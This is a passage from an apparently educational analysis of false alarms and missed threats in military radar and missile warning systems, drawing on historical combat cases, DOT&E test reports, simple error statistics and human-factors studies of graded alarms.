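The Soviet-built SA-2 surface-to-air missile's radar, which NATO called Fan Song, could cause such warnings over a wider area. Nalty explains that its antennas kept scanning after the operators had locked on to a target. This let the operators look for other aircraft while they tracked the first, although they could fire at only one at a time. Several aircraft could therefore receive the same radar's pulses when only one was in danger of attack.

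### Interference from the aircraft itself

An aircraft's own radar and jammer are much closer to its RWR than any hostile radar is, so their signals can interfere with it. Engineers can prevent this by having the receiver shut off briefly whenever the aircraft transmits. The receiver may report the aircraft's own pulses as a threat if it shuts off for too short a time, or miss a real threat if it shuts off for too long. Jammers that transmit for long periods have to pause so that the receiver can detect threats.

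The American EB-66B, a jamming aircraft that flew over North Vietnam, had a severe form of this problem. Nalty reports that noise from its jammers interfered with its own warning equipment. The Air Force therefore paired the EB-66B with the EB-66C, which carried fewer jammers and more equipment for detecting radars. One or two EB-66Bs flew within 15 nautical miles of the target, while an EB-66C stayed beyond missile range and warned them by radio.

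### Threats that produce no warning

A receiver cannot warn of a radar that transmits outside the receiver's frequency bands. The APR-25, which the US Air Force ordered in November 1965, covered only the bands that known threats used. Adding the radar to the receiver's library cannot correct this kind of miss, because the receiver needs different hardware to pick up the signal.

If a receiver covers a radar's band but has no library entry for that radar, the processor's rules determine whether the scope shows an unknown radar, the name of the closest match or nothing. Showing every unknown signal reduces misses but gives crews more symbols to interpret. According to Litton's history, early designers wanted as much signal information as possible, but the growing number of radars forced them to start discarding signals that posed no danger. If the processor wrongly discards a dangerous signal,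 the crew never sees it.

An RWR also gives no warning of heat-seeking missiles, which need no radar. *Above & Beyond*, a pilot's account in Air & Space Magazine, describes a missile launch over Iraq during which neither he nor his wingman had a radar warning. He found this reassuring, but noted that it guaranteed nothing because systems fail. The lack of a warning in the second aircraft also adds less reassurance than it seems to, because two aircraft with the same receiver and threat library will miss the same kinds of threat.

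Recordings can help to separate these causes. The checks below are inferences from how an RWR works, and one complaint may have several causes.

| Pattern in the recordings | Likely cause | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts recur at the same place on many sorties | A friendly or civil radar on the ground | Plot the bearings from several aircraft and compare them with known transmitters |
| Alerts occur only when the aircraft transmits | Interference from its own radar or jammer | Repeat the test with each transmitter switched off |
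| Several aircraft get the same tracking warning together | One beam reaching all of them | Compare the times and signal strengths |
| Brief alerts occur mainly where many radars are active | Errors in sorting pulses | Replay the recorded pulses through the processor |
| One symbol keeps changing between two names | Overlapping library entries | Compare the measured values with both entries |
| Another aircraft recorded a radar, but this one gave no alert | Band coverage, a missing entry or a fault | See whether the receiver recorded any of the pulses |

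### North Vietnam: a warning before the launch

On 23 July 1965, an EB-66C over North Vietnam picked up a Fan Song radar signal. Apparently no missile followed, since Nalty dates the SA-2's debut in Southeast Asia to the next day. On that day, an EB-66C picked up the same signal and radioed a warning. Shortly afterwards, a pilot in a flight of four F-4 Phantoms saw two missiles climbing towards them. The first brought down one Phantom. The other three evaded the second missile and came home, but fragments of the first had damaged all of them, so a warning about a missile aimed at another aircraft was clearly more than a nuisance to them.

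Radar warning equipment on American combat aircraft could detect two later signs of an attack. Operators of the Fan Song radar doubled its pulse rate 30 to 40 seconds before a launch, and the radar began to send guidance commands no more than four seconds after the launch. The doubling gave earlier notice, but it showed only that the battery was preparing to fire. If the operators then held fire, the crew received a launch warning but no missile followed. This was a false alarm if the warning meant that a missile was in the air, but a correct alert if it meant only that a launch might be near.

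EB-66C crews responded to either sign by warning the whole strike force by radio and starting to jam the radar. A fighter pilot who received a warning could make a climbing or diving turn that the missile could not match. If the pilot turned at the first sign and no missile came, the turn disrupted the mission needlessly. Waiting for the guidance signal avoided some unnecessary turns and used up no more than four seconds of the missile's flight. The ground station armed the warhead about 23 seconds after launch, so the pilot usually still had time to turn.

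An SA-2 that missed its target destroyed itself about a minute after launch. A pilot warned by the doubling might therefore have to stay alert for up to 100 seconds before being sure that any missile was gone, and even then might not know whether one had been launched.

Nalty describes how North Vietnamese operators later changed their procedures so that the doubling no longer always preceded a launch. A receiver that relied on the doubling would have given false alarms when a battery prepared to fire but did not, and no early warning when a battery fired without the usual preparation.

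### Israel, 1973: several reasons for silence

At dawn on 7 October 1973, the second day of the Yom Kippur War, Syrian missiles shot down an entire flight of four Israeli A-4 Skyhawks and two aircraft from the next. Many pilots would have had no radar warning, partly because Israel had only 30 RWRs for its 230 Skyhawks that day. These figures come from Doyle's *The Yom Kippur War and the Shaping of the USAF*, which draws on declassified American reports.

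Many pilots also faced the shoulder-launched, heat-seeking SA-7, which an RWR cannot detect. It damaged 26 Skyhawks that managed to return.

The mobile SA-6 homes on a continuous radar signal that the target reflects. A receiver that identifies radars by the interval between pulses can't identify a signal that has no pulses, so it may give no launch warning even if it detects the battery's other radar signals. Popular accounts of the war claim that Israeli receivers did not cover the SA-6's guidance signal, which is plausible given this limitation.

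The evidence for that claim is much weaker than the evidence for the shortage. It comes from a post on SimHQ, a flight-simulation forum, which says that technicians hurriedly modified Israeli receivers, and that by the third day the receivers reliably sounded when an SA-6 was launched. In its conclusions, the American team that examined Israeli losses instead emphasised that Israel had too little electronic countermeasures equipment to prevent large losses.

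Even if the modification worked, it did not solve the problem, because a pilot can receive a correct warning and still have no effective defence. On 17 October, according to Doyle, Israel lost two Skyhawks in nine sorties on the Syrian front, where the missile defences were largely intact. It lost none in 155 sorties on the Egyptian front, where Israeli forces had destroyed or driven back many of the batteries.

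Each of these silences was a miss for a pilot under attack, although a test of the receiver might not count any of them as one. Army Aviation's *Arab ace in the recent 20 day war* reports, citing *International Defense Review*, that Israeli observers in helicopters also watched for launches and alerted attacking aircraft.

### Iraq, 2003: a friendly radar and a real danger

On 24 March 2003, the radar of a US Patriot missile battery locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf in Iraq. The pilot fired a radar-homing missile that damaged the Patriot's radar but hurt nobody, according to the US Central Command statement in Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*. A defence official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) called the attack a mistake and said the radar stood some distance from the main battery.

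The Air Force maintained that the pilot did not know the radar belonged to a Patriot, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's operational testing office, similarly suggested in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot probably knew a missile radar was tracking the aircraft but may have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one.

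These accounts do not establish what the RWR displayed, so the type of error is uncertain. If the scope showed an Iraqi battery, the receiver misidentified the radar and gave a false alarm. If it showed an unknown radar, the receiver correctly detected that a radar was tracking the aircraft, and the pilot misidentified it. If it showed a Patriot, the receiver identified the radar correctly and the mistake came later.

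A Patriot could also endanger friendly aircraft. The day before, one had shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew. Many allied pilots thought the Patriot was a greater threat than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile, according to Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, *The Unseen War*, quoted in Trench Art. When its radar locked on to them, some released chaff, manoeuvred hard and urgently radioed for the battery to break its lock.

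On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot had detected the missile and tried to dodge it. If programmers had reduced false alarms by hiding all friendly radars, they could also have hidden warnings of such attacks. A better display would identify the radar as a Patriot's and still warn the crew when it locked on. The pilot would then know the battery wasn't Iraqi and could call for it to break its lock.

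### How the threat library changes the error profile

Programmers can reduce misses by adding radars to the threat library, but each new entry is another chance for a harmless signal to match a hostile one. Suppose each hostile entry accepts 5% of the possible frequencies and 2% of the possible repetition intervals. A harmless radar with random values then has a 0.1% chance of matching any one entry. With *n* entries that do not depend on each other, its chance of matching at least one is

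1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Invented library | Chance that a harmless radar matches a hostile entry |
|---|---|
| 100 entries for one region | about 10% |
| 500 entries for the whole world | about 39% |
| 100 entries, each accepting twice the range of frequencies and intervals | about 33% |

The regional library causes far fewer false matches, but it leaves out 400 hostile radars. If an enemy brings one of them into the region, the RWR may miss or misidentify it. Wider limits catch radars whose signals have drifted from the recorded values, but they also produce more false matches with harmless radars. The calculation is only a rough guide, because real radars cluster in the same bands and good receivers measure more than two properties.

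When a signal matches both a friendly and a hostile entry in the receiver's library, programmers have to choose what the scope will show. Showing the hostile name reduces misses, and showing the friendly name reduces false alarms. An ambiguous symbol shows that the identification is uncertain, but the pilot must then work out what it means. The best choice also depends on how common each radar is in the area.

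The US laboratory that programs the F-35 tailors a separate library to each major region, and during the aircraft's development it needed several months to create, test and verify one. An urgent reprogramming exercise in 2016 took twice as many hours as the Air Force standard for a mature system, partly because the laboratory could not quickly find ambiguities in the data. It later received better tools, but in 2018 it still lacked enough signal generators to simulate a realistic group of modern missile batteries and their supporting radars. Ambiguities that appear only when many radars transmit together are hard to find in such a laboratory.

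An outdated threat library can cause a receiver to miss new hostile radars and give false alarms for new friendly or civil ones, without any visible change in the cockpit. In 1972, for example, American crews over North Vietnam met a missile-site radar signal in an unfamiliar band, which analysts at first knew only as T-8209. The Americans jammed it with equipment they had designed mainly for use against fighters' radars, so a receiver with an older library might have shown a fighter instead of a missile battery.

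A quiet scope may mean that the area is safe or that the threat library is outdated. Before a deployment, the squadron should check when programmers last updated the library and which region they built it for. Afterwards, analysts should search the recordings for unidentified signals as well as for alerts that crews reported as false.

### What testers found on the F-15

A favourable test result may reveal little about a warning system's errors in combat. DOT&E's *F-15 Eagle Passive Active Warning Survivability System (EPAWSS)* summarises a classified July 2024 report on the F-15's new warning and jamming suite. The office found the suite operationally effective in the environment where the Air Force tested it, but its performance in modern combat environments is unknown because the test ranges could not reproduce them.

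The Air Force tested radar warning in a laboratory in December 2023, using a realistic mission data file and background signals. It also flew the suite over ranges in Florida and Nevada between August 2023 and January 2024 to collect data on how well it located radars and on overall mission success. DOT&E concluded that radar warning, location and jamming all needed improvement in some areas. Its public summary gives no false alarm or miss rate for threat warnings, so a squadron cannot use it to judge how far to trust an alert.

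Old equipment on the ranges makes testing difficult, and so does the need for secrecy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared ‘Effective,’ But Full Extent of Capabilities in Combat* reports that the Air Force limits some open-air tests because adversaries could observe them. Such tests can be kept secret in simulators, but the results depend on how accurately the simulators represent enemy radars and the surrounding signals. The Air Force cleared EPAWSS for full-rate production in early 2025.

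The threat library was a weakness too. DOT&E found the software that assembles the mission data hard to use and too slow to meet updated Air Force requirements. The squadron that programs the data reported 20 deficiencies in the software. A slow update can leave crews flying with a library that lacks a new radar, even if the receiver works well.

False alarms also came from the suite's built-in test, which is supposed to alert crews and maintainers when the equipment has failed. In its earlier report on the suite, DOT&E had warned that inaccurate fault indications could make crews lose confidence in the suite or leave them unaware of a real failure. The built-in test had improved by the time of the operational trials, but it still gave false alarms. If crews learn to ignore these fault messages, they may also ignore a correct one and assume that no radar is tracking them when the receiver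 is silent because it has failed.

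## Reducing and measuring false alarms in a missile warning system

A missile warning system (MWS) has less information than a radar warning receiver, which can compare several properties of each pulse with its library. The MWS detects only a point of light that moves and changes in brightness, and several harmless sources can look much the same for a second or two.

### What a sensor can mistake for a missile

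The entries below follow from the physics of each source rather than from counts in published tests.

| Source | Why it resembles a missile | What may give it away | When that clue fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flare from the same aircraft or a wingman | It appears suddenly, burns very hot and moves. | It falls behind the aircraft that released it. | A wingman's flare can hold a steady bearing for a moment. |
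| Fire on the ground | It is hot, and it brightens as the aircraft flies towards it. | Its bearing drifts as the aircraft passes, and it burns for longer than a rocket motor. | A fire straight ahead hardly drifts. |
| Gunfire | It begins with a sudden hot flash, and tracer rounds keep burning as they approach. | A muzzle flash lasts only thousandths of a second. | Long bursts and tracer last much longer. |
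| Sun glint from water, glass or metal | It is small, bright and sudden. | Sunlight has a different mix of wavelengths from a rocket plume. | A sensor with a single infrared band cannot compare wavelengths, and glint on calm water can hold a steady bearing. |

An ultraviolet sensor largely avoids sun glint if it uses the band that ozone filters out of sunlight, but it can still react to flares, fires and gunfire.

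A missile warning set off by machine-gun fire is a false alarm, and flares do nothing against bullets. But the crew is in real danger, so simply filtering out gunfire hides something they need to know. Some newer systems give a separate warning for it instead. According to DOT&E's *Department of the Navy Large Aircraft Infrared Countermeasures (DoN LAIRCM)*, the Navy's upgraded system also warns of small arms, rocket-propelled grenades and anti-aircraft artillery.

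The AAR-47, a missile warning sensor on many American helicopters and transport aircraft, was vulnerable to bright light. The Navy added a second detector to reduce this vulnerability, and the Air Force for a time used special cables that limited the sensor's exposure. DOT&E's *AN/AAR-47 A(V)2 Upgrade Missile / Laser Warning Receiver* found the upgraded sensor effective on the Navy's KC-130J tanker aircraft. However, every version of the AAR-47 had another limitation that could significantly degrade its detection of threats in certain environments. The details are secret, but DOT&E attributed the limitation to the sensor's older design and urged the Navy and Air Force to make sure crews understood it. Better performance in bright light therefore gave crews no reason to think that the upgraded sensor missed fewer missiles in those environments.

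### What it costs to reject them

A warning system can tell most fires from missiles by how fast they brighten. By the earlier formula for time to impact, a missile seven seconds from impact brightens by about 29% a second. A fire three kilometres ahead of a helicopter flying at 60 metres a second brightens by only 4% a second, but the same fire ahead of a jet flying at 250 metres a second brightens by 17%. If the designer sets a threshold of 20% a second, the system rejects the fire in both cases. But a missile fired from five kilometres away is eleven seconds from impact and at first brightens by only about 18% a second, so the threshold delays the warning by about a second. Flames also flicker, and may briefly brighten as fast as a missile.

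Changes in bearing work well for rejecting fires to the side. A fire three kilometres off the helicopter's side drifts by more than a degree a second. If the sensor needs half a degree of drift to reject a fire, it can reject this one in less than half a second. If the fire is at the same distance but 10 degrees off the nose, rejecting it takes about two and a half seconds. Fires ahead of an aircraft are the hardest to reject because they drift least and brighten most.

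Comparing a source's brightness in two wavelength bands takes less time because the system doesn't have to wait for the source to move. The light in both bands weakens with the square of the distance, so the ratio between them stays roughly the same as the missile approaches. However, the method has a shorter range, because the missile has to be bright enough in both bands. Suppose a sensor can detect a missile in one band at five kilometres, but the missile is four times fainter in the other band, relative to the sensor's noise. The system can then compare the bands only within two and a half kilometres. For a missile fired from five kilometres, the time left before impact falls from eleven seconds to about five.

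The ratio also varies more than this suggests, because air absorbs some wavelengths more than others. Burning fuel, like many rocket motors, produces hot carbon dioxide, so comparing bands will reject sun glint more reliably than it rejects a burning fuel truck.

Designers can also have the system check how a source burns over time. A small charge throws a typical shoulder-launched missile out of its tube, and the main motor ignites a moment later. A processor that checks for this sequence can reject many single flashes and steady fires. It may also reject a real missile whose motor burns differently from those the designers planned for, and at very short range the missile may reach the aircraft before the sequence is complete.

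The simplest remedy is to watch each source for longer. Suppose an MWS looks at each source ten times a second, and that a missile passes each look 98% of the time and a harmless flicker 30% of the time. If the system requires three passes in three looks, it accepts 94% of missiles and 2.7% of flickers. If it requires eight passes in ten looks, it accepts 99.9% of missiles and 0.16% of flickers, so misses and false alarms both fall.

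But the decision now takes one second instead of 0.3 seconds. Based on the flight times of shoulder-launched missiles given earlier, the extra 0.7 seconds means that missiles fired from about 350 metres farther away can arrive before the flares work. If enemies fired evenly from all distances between 500 metres and two kilometres, nearly a quarter of their shots could fall within those extra 350 metres. Watching for longer also does little to prevent false alarms from a fire that burns steadily, because the fire may pass the test on every look.

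### The Army's Common Missile Warning System

The US Army's Common Missile Warning System (CMWS) is an ultraviolet system that warns helicopter and aeroplane crews of infrared missiles and releases flares automatically. In October 2004 the Army tested it with live missiles at a cable range in New Mexico. According to DOT&E's fiscal 2005 report, *Advanced Threat Infrared Countermeasures/Common Missile Warning System (ATIRCM/CMWS)*, the test assessed whether the sensor could detect missiles in flight and trigger the flares in time. The Army used the results to support early fielding in January 2005. In fiscal 2005 it fitted CMWS to 50 Black Hawk helicopters, 13 Chinook helicopters and five C-12 aeroplanes for combat operations in the Middle East and Central Asia.

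Such a test can reveal misses and late warnings, but it exposes the sensor to few of the fires and lights that could trigger false alarms in an inhabited country. In service, CMWS gave crews so many false alarms that the Army stopped using it. The Army allowed crews to use it again after additional training and monitored its performance closely.

DOT&E does not explain how the training helped. Crews may have learned to operate the system correctly, which could reduce the number of false alarms, or to recognise places that set it off. Or they may only have learned to expect false alarms, which might also make them slower to respond to a real missile.

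The Army and the manufacturer also hurried to improve the software. The Army assessed changes between May and August 2005, then adopted a version tailored to its operations at the time. DOT&E said the latest changes were designed to work against a shorter list of threats.

Shortening the list of missiles that the system must detect can reduce false alarms, much as a regional threat library does in a radar warning receiver. The system no longer has to accept the full range of brightness, speed and burn time found among the world's infrared missiles, so it mistakes fewer fires and flares for missiles. However, it may also reject missiles that are not on the list.

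DOT&E's report of the same name for fiscal 2006 found CMWS operationally effective for Iraq and Afghanistan on Chinooks, Black Hawks and C-12s, after trials that began in late 2005. It reached a similar conclusion for Apaches, with some limitations specific to that aircraft. The Army authorised full-rate production in May 2006, and about 500 aircraft carried the system by the time of the report. But DOT&E also found "substantial effectiveness limitations" outside Iraq and Afghanistan, and wanted more development and testing before the Army used CMWS in combat elsewhere.

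The Army therefore probably accepted some additional misses to reduce false alarms, though the published evidence does not prove it. The limitations might have included missed missiles, late warnings, or false alarms from unfamiliar backgrounds. Fewer false alarms may also have resulted partly from better software, which can reduce both false alarms and misses. CMWS might never have reliably detected the missiles removed from the list, in which case removing them caused few additional misses.

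The value of this trade depends on how often enemies fire missiles that are not on the list. In a hypothetical example, the narrower software detects 40% of such missiles instead of 90%. If they make up 5% of launches, the overall detection rate falls by 2.5 percentage points. If an enemy acquires more of them and they rise to 30% of launches, the loss grows to 15 points with the same software.

The list of threats therefore needs regular review. By the time of DOT&E's fiscal 2007 report, about 760 aircraft carried CMWS, and the interim version, adopted to address a false alarm problem, had become standard equipment. DOT&E concluded from the Army's operational reports that the Army should re-examine the threats in Iraq and Afghanistan and quickly find out whether they exposed any limitations in CMWS or its testing. Meanwhile, testing of the version designed for the full list was repeatedly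 postponed. DOT&E expected a test in fiscal 2007 in its 2005 report, in fiscal 2008 in its 2006 report and in fiscal 2010 in its 2007 report.

None of these reports gives a false alarm rate, before or after the changes. They also leave out what caused the false alarms, which missiles the Army dropped from the list and how many launches the system detected. DOT&E put its full findings in a classified report to Congress. It is sensible to keep secret which missiles were dropped, since an enemy could choose to fire them, but crews and commanders who rely on the system need to know that the list is incomplete.

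### Flares and the F-35

The F-35 fighter's Distributed Aperture System is a set of six infrared cameras that cover every direction around the aircraft. Aviation Today's *Raytheon Picked to Produce F-35 Sensor* (2018) lists their uses as missile and aircraft warning, locating launch points, targeting and navigation.

In 2013, DOT&E's *F-35 JSF* reported a high rate of false missile detections when the aircraft or others in its formation released flares during tests. DOT&E concluded that because the system could not tell flares from missiles, its warnings were ineffective and reduced the pilot's situational awareness.

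A warning system with this fault might still detect the first missile of an attack. But if it warns of several more after the pilot releases flares to defeat the first, the pilot cannot tell whether the enemy has fired again, just when a second shot is much more likely than usual.

The fault can also feed itself if each alert releases more flares automatically. Suppose each release has a probability *q* of setting off another alert. One alert then leads to an average of

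1 / (1 − *q*)

releases. At a *q* of 0.5 that is two, and at 0.8 it is five. In a formation, one aircraft's flares might set off alerts in several others. If each release causes one or more new alerts on average, the releases can continue until the dispensers are empty or someone intervenes.

One way to reduce false alarms from an aircraft's own flares is to ignore new sources near them for a few seconds. The system can use the release time to predict roughly where the flares will go, though it would need a data link to do the same for a wingman's. But a missile approaching from behind may be in the same part of the sky as the flares. The system would then be least able to detect a missile just after a launch, because that is often when aircraft release flares.

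The problem apparently continued. DOT&E's *F-35 JSF* report for fiscal 2014 found that the cameras still produced high false alarm rates and false tracks, even with later software. It did not mention flares this time, and the cameras also track aircraft, so some of these errors may have had other causes.

More than a decade later, public sources do not show whether engineers solved the problem. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report, *F-35 Lightning II*, mentions neither the cameras nor missile warning. This is weak evidence that the problem was fixed, because a short public report omits much that testers know. The F-35 programme office told Defense Daily that the number of deficiency reports on the cameras is "not publicly releasable". An official request for information had listed 17, but the office described that as a planning figure for the contractor. POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems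 with Production Decisions* suggested that the law should require DOT&E to give congressional staff unclassified versions of its reports.

The old results might not apply to newer aircraft either. The cameras that DOT&E criticised came from Northrop Grumman, and Lockheed Martin (2018) chose Raytheon to supply replacements from the fifteenth production lot. Deliveries were due from 2023, but problems with new onboard computers delayed aircraft from that lot. By the end of September 2025, testers had not completed any dedicated operational trials of F-35s with those computers. If the new cameras arrived as planned, they had not had such a trial either.

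A fix for false alarms may not survive later software updates, even if tests have confirmed that it works. In fiscal 2025, operational testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on the latest software for F-35s with the older computers, and many of the reports concerned functions that had worked in previous versions. A squadron that receives new software should therefore repeat the flare tests, even if the old software passed them.

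### Counting false alarms and finding misses

False alarms are fairly easy to count in peacetime, because nobody is firing missiles and any missile alert is false. The Navy tested for false alerts on flights to and from a deployment in Yuma, Arizona, during trials of its upgraded system on CH-53E helicopters in 2014 and 2015. Long flights like these take the sensors past many towns, roads and industrial sites at little extra cost. But they pass few burning vehicles and little gunfire, so the false-alarm rate may be higher over a battlefield. DOT&E's public report does not give the number of false alerts.

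Analysts should count false alarms from recordings rather than from what pilots remember. DOT&E found that F-35 pilots have historically under-reported how often they had to reset the aircraft's systems in flight. The maintenance software could not log the resets automatically. Pilots who are used to false alarms may similarly stop mentioning them, and the count would then fall even though the system had not improved.

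Testers cannot count misses in peacetime flying, because nobody is firing missiles at the aircraft. They can fire live missiles at sensors on a cable, but each shot uses up a missile and needs a suitable range. A simulator on the ground is cheaper and can be used with a crew aboard the aircraft. It shines a light at the aircraft, brightening and fading the beam to imitate a missile's plume. Engineers can also feed artificial signals to the real equipment in a laboratory and repeat an attack hundreds of times.

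Tests with simulated missiles are only as accurate as the simulation. DOT&E judged the Navy's 2004 test of the AAR-47 on the KC-130J inadequate because of poor missile simulation, and the Navy had to test again in fiscal 2006. If a simulated plume is too bright, the sensor will detect it too easily, and the test will underestimate the miss rate no matter how many times it is repeated. Live firings are the best check on this, even when there are too few of them to measure the miss rate directly. For CMWS, the Army had a computer model of the whole engagement that might have reduced the need for flight tests, but DOT&E noted in all three of its reports from 2005 to 2007 that the Army had not accredited the model.

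### How much a clean test proves

A test without errors can leave a surprisingly high error rate possible. If false alarms come at random, at an average of *λ* an hour, the chance of having none in *T* hours is

e^(−λT)

If a system averages one false alarm per 10 hours, the chance of none in 30 hours is e^(−3), or about 5%. An analyst who sees no false alarms in 30 hours can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one per 10 hours.

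For misses, let *m* be the probability that the system misses any one missile. The chance of detecting all of *n* missiles is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the test leaves open:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 firings, that is 14%. The table gives similar limits for other results.

| Test result | Highest rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| No false alarm in 30 hours | one per 10 hours |
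| One false alarm in 30 hours | one per 6 hours |
| No false alarm in 300 hours | one per 100 hours |
| No miss in 20 firings | 14% |
| One miss in 20 firings | 22% |
| No miss in 59 firings | 5% |

These figures are limits rather than estimates. After 20 detections in 20 firings, the true miss rate is probably well below 14%, but the test alone cannot show this. A system that detects only 86% of launches, like the one set for a quiet theatre in the earlier example, would pass a 20-missile test about one time in 20 and a ten-missile test more than one time in five.

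A large fleet quickly reveals false alarms that a short test might not. If 68 aircraft each flew 50 hours a month, a rate of one false alarm per 10 hours would produce 340 false alarms a month, although a 30-hour test might have found none. Missed threats would accumulate far more slowly.

Testers also need much less flying time to show that a system is bad than to prove that it is good. The Spokesman-Review reported that the F-35's automatic fault diagnosis, which is separate from its missile warning, gave one false alarm an hour, when the requirement was no more than one per 50 hours. Testers could have seen within a day's flying that it failed. To prove that a system met the requirement, they would need 150 hours without a false alarm.

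Lowering the confidence level from 95% to 80% makes the system look almost twice as good on the same evidence, because 30 hours without a false alarm then rule out rates above one per 19 hours. The Navy's trial used 80% when it measured how long the upgraded system ran between serious failures. The result was 26 hours, against a requirement of 130. Comparisons between warning systems should use figures with the same confidence level.

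The calculations also assume that all the hours or firings are alike, which is rarely true. If only 20 minutes of a 30-hour test took place over cities, a result of no false alarms is still consistent with a rate of up to nine an hour there. If the 20 missiles were five each of four types, a result of no misses is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 45% for any one type. False alarms also come in clusters, since one refinery may set off several alerts as the aircraft passes. Analysts should count encounters with a source as well as alerts, because five alerts from one refinery are a weaker guide to the next flight than five alerts from five different places.

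The Army faced this problem with the infrared system it chose to replace CMWS. DOT&E's *Limited Interim Missile Warning System (LIMWS)* describes a sensor that compares two infrared bands and fits where the old one did. DOT&E considers infrared better than ultraviolet because it improves the system's ability to declare a missile, which makes the flares and jamming more effective.

The Army tested LIMWS in the laboratory, in flight and with real missiles in free flight. The laboratory simulation used response times that testers had measured in flight. These methods complement each other well, because testers can measure false alarms during the flights and use the real missiles to find misses that the simulation overlooks. But to finish sooner, the Army tested a narrower range of conditions than it had originally planned. DOT&E still found LIMWS effective enough to support operations in 2022,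 and put the details in a classified report.

The public account does not identify the conditions that the Army left out. Little was lost if they were nearly the same as others that were tested, but if the Army left out a whole type of missile or terrain, the remaining results give little information about it, however good they are. DOT&E also found that LIMWS had flown too few hours to give more than limited confidence in its reliability.

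Recordings of false alarms are much easier to collect than recordings of missile firings, so a programme can reduce false alarms without noticing that its system now misses more missiles. Suppose engineers replay 100 recorded false alarms and 20 recorded missile firings through new software, which rejects 80 of the false alarms and detects every missile. They can be confident that the software removes at least 70% of such false alarms. But with only 20 firings, they cannot rule out that it now misses one missile in seven. Before accepting the software, a squadron should ask how many missile firings the engineers replayed, of which types and from what distances.

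## Choosing alert levels and automatic responses

Once engineers have improved a sensor as far as they can and set its threshold, they still have to choose how many levels of alert to give the crew and whether the system releases flares by itself or leaves that to the pilot. These choices change how much harm false alarms and misses do, even if the sensor makes just as many of them.

### Separating possible threats from probable ones

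A single tone leaves out much of what the detector has measured. If an MWS scores each bright point from 0 to 100 and alerts at 40, the pilot hears the same tone for a doubtful 41 as for a near-certain 95. A likelihood alarm adds a second, higher threshold. Scores between the two thresholds produce a "possible threat" alert, and higher scores produce a "probable threat" alert.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alerts in 1988. People did a tracking task while judging whether four numbers on a display came from a signal or from noise, and an automatic monitor indicated how likely a signal was. The graded alerts helped people divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily demand more attention. However, grading the alerts helped only when the workload was high, and only four people took part.

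An alert level can show how urgent a threat is or how likely it is to be real. Many collision warnings go from amber to red as the time to impact shrinks, while a likelihood alarm does so as the evidence gets stronger. A missile fired from very close may be a second from impact while the evidence for it is still weak. A pilot who reads "possible" as "not yet urgent" would then wait instead of responding immediately.

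### What a second level can gain, and how pilots can lose it

Suppose an MWS gives 100 alerts, of which 20 are true. With one alert level, every alert has a 20% chance of being true. A second threshold splits them into 20 strong alerts, 16 of them true, and 80 weak alerts, 4 of them true. The PPV is now 80% for a strong alert and 5% for a weak one, so the pilot knows much more about each alert from the same sensor detections.

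This knowledge is useful only if it changes what the pilot does. Suppose, with invented values, that a missile does 500 units of harm if the pilot does nothing, 100 if the aircraft releases flares, and 50 if it also turns hard. When there is no missile, releasing flares does 1 unit of harm, and releasing flares and turning hard does 26.

| Response to the 100 alerts | Total harm |
|---|---|
| One level: flares at every alert | 2,080 |
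| One level: flares and a hard turn at every alert | 3,080 |
| Two levels: flares at weak alerts, flares and a turn at strong ones | 1,380 |
| Two levels: nothing at weak alerts, flares and a turn at strong ones | 2,904 |

The second level reduces the harm by a third, because the pilot can reserve the turn, which itself does harm, for alerts that are probably true. If the pilot ignores the weak alerts, the four missiles among them do 2,000 units of harm, and the total harm is greater than if the pilot released flares at every alert from a one-level system. Ignoring the weak alerts has the same effect as raising the threshold, except that the pilot still hears 80 alerts that lead to no action.

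Ignoring weak alerts is sensible when even the mildest response has serious drawbacks. If only 5% of alerts are real (a PPV of 5%), responding is worthwhile only if ignoring a real missile is more than 19 times as bad as responding to a false alarm. Releasing flares easily meets that condition, but abandoning an attack may not.

The labels also depend on the base rate. If missiles became ten times rarer and everything else stayed the same, only about 29% of the strong alerts and 0.5% of the weak ones would be true. A display that still labelled the strong alerts "probable" would be misleading, so a squadron should recalculate both figures when it moves to a different theatre.

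### Tests of likelihood alarms

Bustamante and Bliss (2005) found in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* that people with a likelihood alarm may respond to fewer alerts overall but are more likely to respond to the true ones. The benefit was clearest when people were busy.

In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) ran a larger test in which 60 people did the arithmetic and quality-control tasks from Manzey and colleagues' simulated chemical plant. An alarm system examined 100 containers and gave 68 alerts, about 29 of them true. Half the participants got identical red alarms for all 68. The other half got 16 red alarms, 14 of them true, and 52 amber warnings, about 15 of them true. Half of each group could also check alerts against a picture that always showed the right answer.

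| | Single alarm | Strong alert (red) | Weak alert (amber) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that were true | 43% | 88% | 29% |
| Acted on by people who could not check | about 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Acted on at once by people who could check | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Checked first by people who could check | 92% | 37% | 92% |

People with the graded alarm trusted it more and completed more arithmetic, whether or not they could check. They also made fewer wrong decisions about the containers when they could not check, but both groups made equally few when they could.

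Wiczorek and Manzey say the graded alarm reduced both kinds of error, but their response rates suggest that nearly all the improvement was in needless repairs. People who could not check the alerts could not tell which ones within a level were true. Those with the single alarm would therefore have repaired about 20 faulty containers and 27 good ones, and those with the graded alarm 18 or 19 faulty containers and about 13 good ones. This was a clear gain in an experiment that penalised both mistakes equally. If a miss were 500 times as bad as a false alarm, even one extra miss would outweigh the 14 or so needless repairs avoided.

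Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) found less benefit in a follow-up, *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*. They gave 44 students the same kind of task without any means of checking, and added a version with three levels of alert. Every version gave 68 alerts.

| | Red | Amber | Yellow | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level: acted on | 38 of 68 | – | – | 38 of 68 |
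| Two levels: acted on | 16 of 16 | – | 12 of 52 | 28 of 68 |
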